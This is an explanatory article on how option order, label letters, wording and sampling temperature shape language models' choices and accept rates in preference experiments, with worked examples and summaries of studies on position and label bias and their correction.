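# How option order, wording and sampling temperature affect the choices of language models

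## What does a language model's accept rate measure?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Chat assistants run on language models, and people increasingly ask them to make decisions, such as how to split savings between investments, what to concede in a negotiation, or which of two jobs to do first. To find out what a model tends to choose when its instructions leave the choice open, researchers usually offer it a choice many times and count how often it takes a particular option. The accept rate is the share of times it takes that option.

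The method comes from economics, where researchers commonly infer people's preferences from their choices. Two things complicate its use with language models. A model's answer is sampled at random, so the same question can get different answers. The probability of each answer also depends on the exact text of the question, including details unrelated to the content of the options, such as which one comes first.

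### From scores to a choice

A model reads and writes text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To produce the next token, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

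Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probabilities, and temperatures above 1 flatten them. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Suppose a prompt asks for "A" or "B", and only three tokens have a non-negligible probability of coming first in the reply. Their logits are 2 for "A", 1 for "B", and −1 for "I", which would begin a reply such as "I can't decide". At T = 1, the model answers "A" with a probability of 70.5 percent and "B" with 26 percent, and starts with "I" in the remaining 3.5 percent of cases. Among valid replies, those that name one of the options, the share of "A" is 73 percent. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to that of "B" is exactly 1,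 the difference between their logits. At T = 0.5, the probability of "A" would be 88 percent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that economists have long used this same mathematics to model human choice. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Economists have to estimate the fixed values from people's observed choices. In a language model the logits play that role, and anyone with access to the model can read them directly. The mathematics doesn't establish whether the logits behave like a stable preference, so that has to be tested. When Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on pairs of investments, moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

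Their experiment used immediate answers, in which the model gives a single token with no reasoning before it. In a reasoned answer, the model first writes out its reasoning, and each token it samples affects the logits for the tokens that follow. The final logits for "A" and "B" therefore depend on which reasoning the model happened to sample. A reasoned answer still has a choice probability, but it is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, so it cannot be read from a single set of logits.

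*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that covers both cases. The probability of a choice is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that express it, so "A", "Option A" and a paragraph ending in "A" all count towards the same choice. Nobody can compute this sum for long replies, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimated it by sampling replies, assigning each one to an option by a fixed rule, and calculating each option's share of the replies.

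### The parts of a choice prompt

A researcher might want to know how often a model accepts an offer to translate a letter when the alternative is sorting eighty words into alphabetical order. The prompt might read, "Pick one task. A: translate this letter. B: sort these eighty words. Reply with A or B only."

The options are the two tasks, and their order is translation first, sorting second. The labels are the letters A and B, but they could also be 1 and 2, or the names of the tasks. The wording is all the text that describes the tasks and asks for the choice. For example, "Pick one task" could become "Which task would you prefer?" without changing the options. The answer format here is a letter alone. A prompt version is one exact text, with a specific order, assignment of labels and wording.

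The format limits which answers a model can give. The example is a forced choice, so the model can't decline or report indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan et al., 2026) also allowed the answers "Equal" and "Depends" for a set of moral dilemmas. It excluded these answers when ranking the models' preferences and reported how often they occurred separately. A model that would often answer "Equal" has to choose a side when the prompt offers only A and B, so its accept rate then includes choices it might not otherwise have made.

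Prompts also differ in what follows the choice. In the example, the model only names a letter, so its choice is stated but not acted on. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to act on their choices. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between two questions to answer, or between two pieces of professional work. They named the letter on the first line and then began the task. If a model does not reason beforehand, this is still an immediate answer, however much text follows the letter. On the professional tasks, the researchers cut the output off at 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

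Wang and colleagues argue that a model's choice is more informative when the model has to do the work it chooses, by analogy with experiments in which human subjects receive what they pick and so have a reason to pick honestly. The analogy is loose, since the only stake for the model is the task itself. Still, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the general idea in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and the preferences they inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

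### Two sources of variation

Replies vary because random sampling produces different answers to the same prompt version, and because changing the version may change the choice probability itself. An overall rate mixes these two sources of variation. In the following invented example, three models receive the translation offer in four versions, which combine two orders with two wordings. Each percentage is the model's probability of taking the translation.

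| Prompt version | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation first, "Pick one task" | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Translation first, "Which would you prefer?" | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Translation second, "Pick one task" | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Translation second, "Which would you prefer?" | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Variance within versions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
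| Variance between versions | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

All three models accept 60 percent of the time. Model X leans mildly towards the translation, and nothing about the prompt affects it. Model Z always gives the same answer within three of the four versions, and which answer it gives depends mostly on the order. The last two rows show the variance within and between versions. If p is the probability of accepting under one version, the variance of a single yes-or-no reply to that version is p(1−p), and the average of this over the four versions is the variance within versions. The variance of the four probabilities around 0.6 is the variance between versions. For every model the two add up to 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4, so the accept rate determines their total but not how much each contributes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same identity, the law of total variance,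 to test scores, to separate differences between questions from the randomness of the model's replies.

Real models can be as extreme as Model Z. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 one dilemma forty times, with the labels swapped in half the prompts. The model answered "B" every time. Since "B" stood for each side of the dilemma in half the prompts, the average came to exactly 50 percent.

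To tell the two sources apart, a researcher has to ask each version of a question repeatedly and also vary the version. Scherrer and colleagues did this with 28 models and 1,367 moral scenarios, asking about each scenario in six forms (three templates, each with two option orders). They measured how uncertain a model was within a form and, separately, how far its answers agreed across forms. Some models appeared uncertain even on scenarios with an obviously better action. Of these, some were uncertain whatever the form of the question, while others appeared uncertain because their answers changed with the form.

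Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the noise from repeated sampling and rewording with the differences between models, which researchers usually want to interpret. They gave twelve models ten survey questions about values, repeating one prompt ten times and then trying thirty rewordings of the instructions around the question. For each model and question, they added the spread across repeats to the spread across rewordings and divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases they could compute, meaning that the noise in one model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models.

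That result needs some care, because adding the two spreads gives a larger figure than combining them as independent errors would. The study also collected only one reply per rewording and ran the commercial models at their default temperatures, so those models' spread across rewordings probably includes some random variation from sampling. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how test scores respond to changes in the prompt, treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound for a similar reason.

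How much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from repeated sampling depends heavily on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 percent of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt and 11 percent to sampling. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4 percent for the prompt and 34 percent for sampling. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, traced only 2.7 percent of the variance on a multiple-choice knowledge test to the prompt. Responses to questions with a correct answer may well vary less with the prompt than preferences do, but the split for a new offer has to be measured.

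Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always output its highest-scoring token, so in principle the repeats agree. Messing warns that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, because a model that gives its top token a 60% probability then repeats its answer just as consistently as one that gives it 99%. A temperature of zero also doesn't remove the differences between prompt versions.

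### What has to come with the number

The accept rate is the share of valid replies in which a model takes the offered option, averaged over a stated set of prompt versions and settings. It equals Σ_v w_v p_v, where p_v is the probability that a valid reply to version v takes the offered option and w_v is that version's weight.

The researcher chooses the weights. Scherrer and colleagues gave their six question forms equal weight. They acknowledge that a natural distribution over forms is hard to establish, since it would require a model of how typical users ask, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. In the invented table, for example, a researcher who always listed the translation first would report 60 percent for Model X, 80 for Model Y and 100 for Model Z, and would conclude that the three differ sharply. A researcher who averaged all four versions would report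 the same rate for all three.

So "the model accepts 60 percent of the time" is incomplete without the test conditions. A full statement would be that the model took the translation in 60 percent of its valid replies, averaged over these four versions with equal weight, at temperature 1, with immediate answers and a forced choice. Under Messing's rule, texts may share an average only if they keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A change in any of these belongs in a separate rate, because it may change what the prompt measures. Researchers also can't control some settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, tells customers in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets.

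An accept rate based on valid replies needs to be reported with the number of valid replies. Suppose one version gets 100 valid replies, 80 of them acceptances, while another gets only 20 valid replies, 4 of them acceptances, because the model refuses the rest. The average of the two rates is 50 percent, and the pooled rate is 84 out of 120, or 70 percent. Neither figure shows that the model mostly refused to answer the second version. Some models refuse certain questions every time. In a survey by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama 3.1 8B declined two of the ten questions under every prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its variation on those questions as undefined, because a zero would have looked like perfect stability. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) is a useful example of how to report these details. For every scenario, it lists the number of samples, how the order of the options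 was balanced, what was used to read the decision from the reply, and the denominator of the rate.

### Why researchers count choices

Researchers have other ways to study a choice in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of such models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of two open-weight models to train a linear formula that predicts which tasks the models would choose. They also caution that these preferences may belong to the persona a model has adopted, which a different prompt could replace.

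The companies behind most leading commercial models do not release the parameters, and many do not reveal token probabilities either. When neither is available, an outside researcher has only the prompts and the replies. The accept rate is the simplest summary of which offers the model accepted and declined. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in a sense that suits this evidence, to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything about it.

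A model's accept rate for a single offer is weak evidence of its disposition. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on a fixed schedule of offers in a bargaining game and varied what the models would get for refusing. One model accepted every offer. In 540 games it took 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40. From its 100 percent accept rate alone, a reader might have concluded that it was disposed to make deals. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold for refusing at the level the payoffs called for.

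## How far does the order of the options move the choice?

A position effect is a change in the probability of choosing an option that comes from its place in the list. Much of the early evidence concerned tests with right answers. In 2024 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka showed that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could change GPT-4's scores considerably. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) cites this result as a sign of how severe the problem is. Such effects are easy to notice on a test because it has an answer key, but a choice between two acceptable tasks has no key, so a researcher can only find a position effect by changing the order and comparing the choices.

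### Measuring the effect in Elo points

Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options in every trial, and their 20 models had to start work on whatever they picked. They published estimates of the effect of position for two of their three experiments. In one, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from 900 pairs built mostly from real questions on the website Quora. In the other, they chose between two professional tasks, from 720 pairs taken from GDPval, a collection of work assignments in 44 occupations.

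To get these estimates they fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score and derives the odds of a choice from the difference between the two scores. They added a position term, α, which counts in favour of whichever option comes first:

odds of picking the first option = 10^((S_first − S_second + α)/400)

The scores and α are in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A positive α favours the first option and a negative α favours the second. If the two options have equal scores, the odds of choosing the first are 10^(α/400), and the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

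Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the most extreme α in the study, 964 on professional tasks. Between two tasks that it otherwise rated equally, the odds of it picking the first would be 10^(964/400), or 257 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6 percent. The second task would need a score 964 points higher to have an even chance. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had a much weaker bias in the opposite direction, with an α of −62 on questions. Its odds of picking the first of two equally rated questions would be 10^(−62/400), or 0.70 to 1, which is a probability of about 41 percent.

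The table applies the same conversion to eight of the 20 models.

| Model | α, questions | Picks first if equal | α, professional tasks | Picks first if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 483 | 94% | 964 | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | −244 | 20% | 716 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | 18% | −639 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −284 | 16% | 196 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −162 | 28% | 34 | 55% |
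| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 45% | 320 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | 41% | 16 | 52% |
| GPT 5.4 | −62 | 41% | −78 | 39% |

### No general advantage for the first option

Of the 20 models, 14 leaned towards the second option on questions, while 15 leaned towards the first on professional tasks. The estimated lean changed direction between the two experiments for 11 models. For five of these, at least one estimate is close to zero, but for the other six, both estimates are more than twice their stated margin of error.

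The direction of the bias can also change from one version of a model to the next. Wang and colleagues ran two successive Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning. The two behaved almost identically on questions, but on professional tasks Sonnet 4.5 would pick the first of two equally rated options 2 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 would pick it 76 percent of the time. Using the bias measured in Sonnet 4.5 to correct the choices of Sonnet 4.6 would have made the error worse. All 20 models in the table predate the releases of September 2026, and the difference between the two Sonnets is a good reason not to extrapolate to newer models.

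It is unclear why the professional tasks produced larger effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may strengthen a model's bias towards the first or last thing it reads. However, in *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that prompt length had only a weak influence on position bias when models compared the quality of two answers. The two prompts also differed in wording. One asked the model which question it preferred to answer, while the other told it that it would be assigned one of two tasks and asked for its preference beforehand.

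Position effects were smaller in models that reason before answering. The absolute value of α averaged 94 on questions and 101 on professional tasks for models that always or sometimes reasoned, against 230 and 417 for models that never did. A model with an α of 101 picks the favoured position 64 percent of the time between equal options, and one with an α of 417 picks it 92 percent of the time. But the comparison is between different models, and most of those without reasoning were also older and less capable, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

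Option A always came first in these prompts, so α includes any preference for the letter A as well as for the first position. Because α is a single number for each model and experiment, it could also be near zero for a model that favoured the first option in half the pairs and the second in the rest, even if order affected every choice. The small values for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on professional tasks are therefore good evidence that neither model consistently favoured the first or second option, but weaker evidence that order did not matter.

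Position effects can also distort other findings, such as Wang and colleagues' count of cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A model that always takes the first option will produce cycles under some random orders, whatever its preferences among the tasks. Less capable models had more cycles, which suggests that their preferences are less coherent. When the researchers left out models with an α beyond 200 in either direction, the correlation between capability and cycles on questions weakened only a little, from −0.67 to −0.60. On professional tasks, it was −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers still prefer the results for all models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever produces it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but it means the cycle count partly measures position bias.

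### Why order matters most in close choices

Even if α is constant, it changes some choices much more than others. With an α of 200 and two options with equal scores, the model picks a given option 76 percent of the time when it comes first and 24 percent when it comes second, a difference of 52 percentage points. If that option instead leads by 600 points, roughly the gap between the most and least popular types of question in the Quora experiment, the model picks it 99 percent of the time when it comes first and 91 percent when it comes second, a difference of 8 points. The bias is the same size in log-odds in both cases, but it changes the probability less when the model already strongly prefers one option.

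Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested this in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) by making the same questions progressively harder to decide. They started with 7,609 reading questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They first gave five models the passage that contained the answer, then removed the passage, and finally replaced both answers with absurd ones unrelated to the question. They also used two existing English datasets in which the preferred answer reflects human judgement. In one, the models choose the more useful of two answers to a question, and in the other, the more persuasive of two replies in an online debate.

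Each model received every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model picked the designated answer when it came first than when it came second. The designated answer is the correct or preferred one, except in the absurd condition, where it is an arbitrary one of the two.

| Choice | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2 | Phi-4 14B |
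|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage shown | +9 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Passage removed | +37 | +3 | +15 | −7 | −12 |
| Two absurd answers | +54 | −18 | +35 | −27 | +42 |
| More useful answer | +47 | +17 | +30 | −5 | +28 |
| More persuasive reply | −35 | −52 | −49 | −30 | −64 |

When the models were given the passage, the order of the answers had almost no effect on four of the five. When both answers were absurd, order shifted every model's choices by at least 18 points. Labruna and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to show that. They also changed the instructions when the passage was missing, telling the models to choose the more plausible answer even if they thought neither was correct.

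Some of the differences also reflect invalid replies. When the passage was missing, Llama 3.1 8B gave 507 invalid replies with the correct answer first and 2,026 with it second. If invalid replies are counted as incorrect, as they seem to be in the published accuracies, this increase could account for about 20 points of the model's 37-point difference. An accept rate based only on valid replies would show a smaller effect.

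The direction of the bias depends on the kind of choice as well as on the model. Phi-4 leaned very slightly towards the first answer when it had the passage, towards the second when it didn't, and strongly towards the first when both answers were absurd. A constant bias that had more effect in some conditions would explain why the measured bias grows, but it can't explain why it changes direction.

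The effect is clearest in the debate replies, where all five models leaned towards the second reply by 30 points or more. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online discussions that stronger arguments tend to come later, as rebuttals of weaker ones. That's plausible, but they didn't test it. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) instead links the direction to the quality of the options. Models favour the first option when all the options are good and later ones when they are worse.

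### Identical and nearly identical options

When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investment portfolios, most of them strongly favoured one label. On an index where 1 means equal treatment, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000. Six of the seven open-weight models, all but Gemma 4, favoured the first option to some degree. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. It does matter for measuring preferences, because it shows how a model chooses when only label and order distinguish the options, and many offers of interest are almost as evenly matched.

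A model can pick the first of two identical options nearly every time and still have only a weak bias toward it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two products to a customer. When the products were identical and had the same price, every model picked the first one nearly every time. The researchers then raised the price of one product in steps to find how much extra the first position was worth. For the models that respond sharply to price, the advantage disappeared at a premium of 3.2 percent or less. For GPT-4o mini, it took 14 percent. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, a premium of more than 80 percent was still not enough, largely because price has little effect on their choices. The premium needed to overcome the bias therefore differed at least 25-fold between models with nearly the same choice rate.

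Order had a much smaller effect on GPT-4o's choices when one of the products came with a sales claim, such as an expert recommendation. Over 14,976 trials, GPT-4o picked the first product 56.3 percent of the time overall, and about 65 percent of the time where the claim had little influence on the choice.

Llama 3.1 8B's results across these studies suggest that a model's position bias is not fixed. It treated identical portfolios more evenly than any other model Buchanan and Foster tested, scoring 0.836 on their index, but picked the first option in about 97 percent of trials in the shopping experiments. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its α corresponds to picking the first of two equal options 40 percent of the time for questions and 91 percent for professional tasks.

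In an April 2026 benchmark, Lech Mazur, who publishes language model benchmarks and posts as @LechMazur (2026), had 27 models judge 193 pairs of nearly identical stories in both orders. Two models had created each pair by making the same small edit to a story, according to *Ingest*, a third party's notes on the published data. On average, the judges picked the first story 63 percent of the time. Among pairs where it named a winner in both orders, the median judge chose a different story after the order was swapped in 45 percent of cases.

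The data contain only one reply for each judge, pair and order (10,422 in all), so a reversal may reflect random sampling rather than a position effect. If a model picks a given story with probability p in either order, it will name different winners with probability 2p(1−p), which is never more than 50 percent. The median of 45 percent could therefore be due to sampling noise alone, and the 63 percent is better evidence of a general lean towards the first story. GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting reversed its verdict in 66 percent of pairs, which sampling noise alone can't explain.

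This result is surprising for GPT-5.4, which had one of the smaller position effects in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A model that picks the first option 41 percent of the time would reverse its verdict in about 52 percent of evenly matched pairs. The difference could come from the task, the reasoning setting or the prompt, and neither study can show which.

The judges could also declare a tie, which makes the reversal rates harder to compare. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, 20 percent, but it named a winner in both orders for only 55 percent of the pairs. If it had been forced to pick a winner every time, order would presumably have had the most influence on the remaining pairs. Because the stories were so similar, the results are also weak evidence of how often models would reverse a choice between clearly different options.

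### When the average hides the effect

Some studies find only small position effects. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first of two persuaders between 45 and 58 percent of the time, and the other three picked the second 60 to 65.5 percent of the time. That task has right answers, which should limit the influence of order. But the effect can also be small when the list is long and the choice is a matter of taste. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models chose from a randomly ordered list of 48 songs. Most of them chose about equally often from every part of the list, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred songs near the top.

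Picking the first option about half the time overall is weak evidence that order doesn't affect a model's individual choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which older models chose between texts written by people and by models, seeing each pair in both orders. The models picked the same position both times in 8 to 84 percent of pairs, depending on the run, with a median of 40 percent. The rate of picking the first text ranged from 11 percent for GPT-3.5 on film summaries to 92 percent for Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions. This rate could also change between repeated runs. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 comparison on the same day gave 11 and 49 percent, so someone who ran it only once could have found either a very strong bias towards the second text or almost none.

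## Does the model favour a position or a label?

Most choice prompts call the first option A and the second option B. When a researcher swaps the options and leaves the letters in place, each option gets both a new position and a new letter. If the swap changes how often the model picks an option, the cause could be a position effect, a label effect (a change caused by the letter, number or name attached to an option) or both. Wang and colleagues' Elo estimates have this ambiguity.

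Cancelling the bias requires accounting for both position and label. Suppose a researcher swaps the order of the two tasks but keeps each task's letter, so that the translation is A in every prompt and comes first in half of them. This cancels the effect of position, but a model that favours the letter "A" will still choose the translation too often.

### Crossing labels with positions

Four prompt versions are enough to separate the effects. The translation comes first or second, and in each position its letter is A or B. If the effects simply add up on the log-odds scale, then

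log-odds of taking the translation = d ± p ± l

Here d is the model's preference for the translation over the sorting task. The position effect p is added when the translation comes first and subtracted when it comes second. The label effect l is added when the translation is labelled A and subtracted when it is labelled B.

The two versions with the letters in alphabetical order have log-odds of d + p + l and d − p − l. Half the difference between them is p + l, so these versions give only the sum of the two effects. In the versions that list B before A, the log-odds are d + p − l and d − p + l, and half the difference is p − l. A researcher can solve for p and l using both differences.

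The table gives invented examples, showing how often a model would take the translation.

| What drives the choice | First, called A | Second, called B | First, called B | Second, called A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the translation | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First position | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Letter "A" | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| First position and "A", each half as strong | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
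| First position and "B", equally strong | 50% | 50% | 94% | 6% |

A researcher who used only alphabetical prompts would see just the first two columns of figures. Three different biases would produce the same figures, 80 and 20 percent. The model in the last row would seem unbiased, because its two strong biases cancel when B comes second.

The effects of position and label are not always additive. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recommendation system that strongly favoured the label "A" in first position and "D" in fourth. A single number can't describe how strongly such a system favours a letter, because that depends on the letter's position.

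### The case for labels

The best-known argument that labels matter more than position comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters, Llama 30B chose "A" 35 percent of the time and "D" 16 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured "C", choosing it 32 percent of the time.

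Researchers measured the bias by calculating how often a model was right when each letter held the correct answer, then taking the standard deviation of these rates across the letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it was 5.5 percentage points. They then shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear in any position, as in B, D, A, C. The spread across letters hardly changed, at 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0. On a second benchmark, ARC, the spread was 3.3 points normally, 3.7 with shuffled letters and 0.6 without letters.

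Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a prior on the label tokens, meaning that a model gives some letters more probability than others independently of the options' content. The shuffling result is good evidence that letters had an effect of their own in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The removal result is harder to interpret, because removing the letters also changed how the model answered. For the open-weight models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, which is a different task from naming a letter. The bias also remained pronounced in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B after the letters were removed. In two Llama 2 models it rose slightly on two of the benchmarks, perhaps because the letter and position effects had been partly cancelling each other.

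### How PriDe corrects for the prior

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter multiplied by its probability for the option's content. If a model answers "A" with 80 percent probability when A is the translation and 60 percent when A is the sorting task, the correction works as follows.

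1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5 percent, and ask each one several times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. With two options, this means both orders.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option has now been under every letter, so the contents contribute equally to each average and only the prior differs. In the example, the averages correspond to √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 for "A" and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 for "B". Rescaled to sum to one, the prior is 71 percent for "A" and 29 percent for "B".
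3. Average the priors over all the questions in the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to sum to one.

When A is the translation, the division gives 0.80/0.71 = 1.13 for the translation and 0.20/0.29 = 0.69 for sorting, or 62 percent for the translation after rescaling. The swapped prompt also gives 62 percent. The two results must agree because the prior came from these same two prompts. The correction works on other questions only if the bias is about the same size.

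In the 2023 experiments that assumption held fairly well. The estimated priors were stable whether the sample contained 2 or 20 percent of the questions, and a prior estimated on one school subject reduced the bias in others. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different, so Zheng and colleagues advised estimating a new prior when the material changes.

PriDe can't show whether letters or positions matter more. The letters stay in alphabetical order throughout, so the prior contains both effects, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs token probabilities, which GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't provide, so they estimated each set of probabilities from 100 sampled replies.

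Later work has made PriDe look less useful for measuring individual choices. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models and model versions on 12 benchmarks. It separated how often a model's chosen option changes when the options rotate (the flip rate) from how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters (the skew). The product of the two is the overall unevenness in a model's use of letters.

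Suppose that 40 percent of a model's two-option choices flip, and that in three-quarters of those it answers "A" in both orders. Its overall share of "A" is then 60 percent. A correction could lower this to 50 percent by making half of the flipping choices "A" and half "B", but order would still decide 40 percent of the choices. Corrections of the PriDe type had a similar effect, mainly reducing the skew and removing almost none of the flips, whereas combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of them. Ok and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation by Guda and colleagues in which PriDe lowered Zheng and colleagues' measure of bias but, on average, raised other measures of bias.

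### The letter "A" in survey questions

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a United States census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions had no right answer for a model, since they asked about things such as the sex or health insurance of an unspecified person. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer letter and averaged over different orders of the answers, so an unbiased model would choose "A" 1/k of the time on a question with k answers. All 43 models showed a substantial bias involving "A", which was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

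In that experiment "A" always came first, so the result for the 43 models doesn't show that the letter was responsible. In a smaller follow-up with five families of open-weight models, researchers randomized the letters and positions independently, 3,000 times per question. Label and position effects were both statistically significant for most questions. The label effect was more common, and the preference for "A" was generally stronger than the preference for the first position. Position effects also declined more in larger models than label effects did.

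Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. They tested this by replacing the label "B" with "I", which is even more common at the start of a sentence, and the small models then favoured "I". This supports their explanation for small models not trained to follow instructions, but the explanation fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for "C" less well. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent favourite letter among models of different sizes trained on the same data, which suggests that letter frequency in the training text is not the whole explanation.

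### Letters against symbols

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied labels and positions independently. They showed GPT-4 three sets of five items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. The first set was always labelled A or #, so the model chose between B and C or between % and *. They varied the order of the labels, the order of the sets, the type of label (letters or symbols), the wording ("closer" or "farther") and whether they asked for an explanation. They tested all 32 resulting versions of each of 180 triplets at a temperature of zero. They had drawn the sets at random, so the content should not have favoured either label or either position.

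GPT-4 picked the first option 63 percent of the time overall, but this position effect was much stronger with symbols as labels (73 percent) than with letters (54 percent). With letters, it picked B over C 74 percent of the time.

The published averages also imply how the model behaved under each label order, assuming the 5 percent of replies that failed were spread evenly. The last row comes from a second experiment that used single words instead of sets. The effects p and l are in log-odds, and a positive l means the model favours B or %.

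| Labels and material | Picks first option, usual label order | Picks first option, reversed label order | p | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, sets of five | 78% | 29% | 0.19 | 1.07 |
| % and *, sets of five | 78% | 69% | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| B and C, single words | 81% | 48% | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With the labels in their usual order, letters and symbols both produced 78 percent, but the bias came mostly from the label in one case and mostly from the position in the other. An experiment limited to that order would have missed this difference. With single words, label and position had about equal effects.

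### Other labels, or none

No pair of labels has proved neutral for every model. In GPT-4, symbols almost removed the label effect but greatly increased the position effect. Llama 3.1 picked % over * 77 percent of the time, as often as it picked B over C. GPT-3's label effect was stronger with symbols than with letters. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried R, S, N and other letters with similar frequencies in English, label effects became somewhat less common, but position effects grew substantially in models of every size. Zheng and colleagues found no remarkable improvement in GPT-3.5 Turbo from lower-case letters, numbers or letters in brackets.

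These results suggest that a model relies more on position when the labels give it a weaker cue, so a researcher who changes the labels has to measure the position effect again. Using several pairs of labels, with each label attached equally often to each option, is safer than relying on one supposedly neutral pair. This shows whether the accept rate depends on the choice of labels, although it doesn't remove the label effect from any single prompt.

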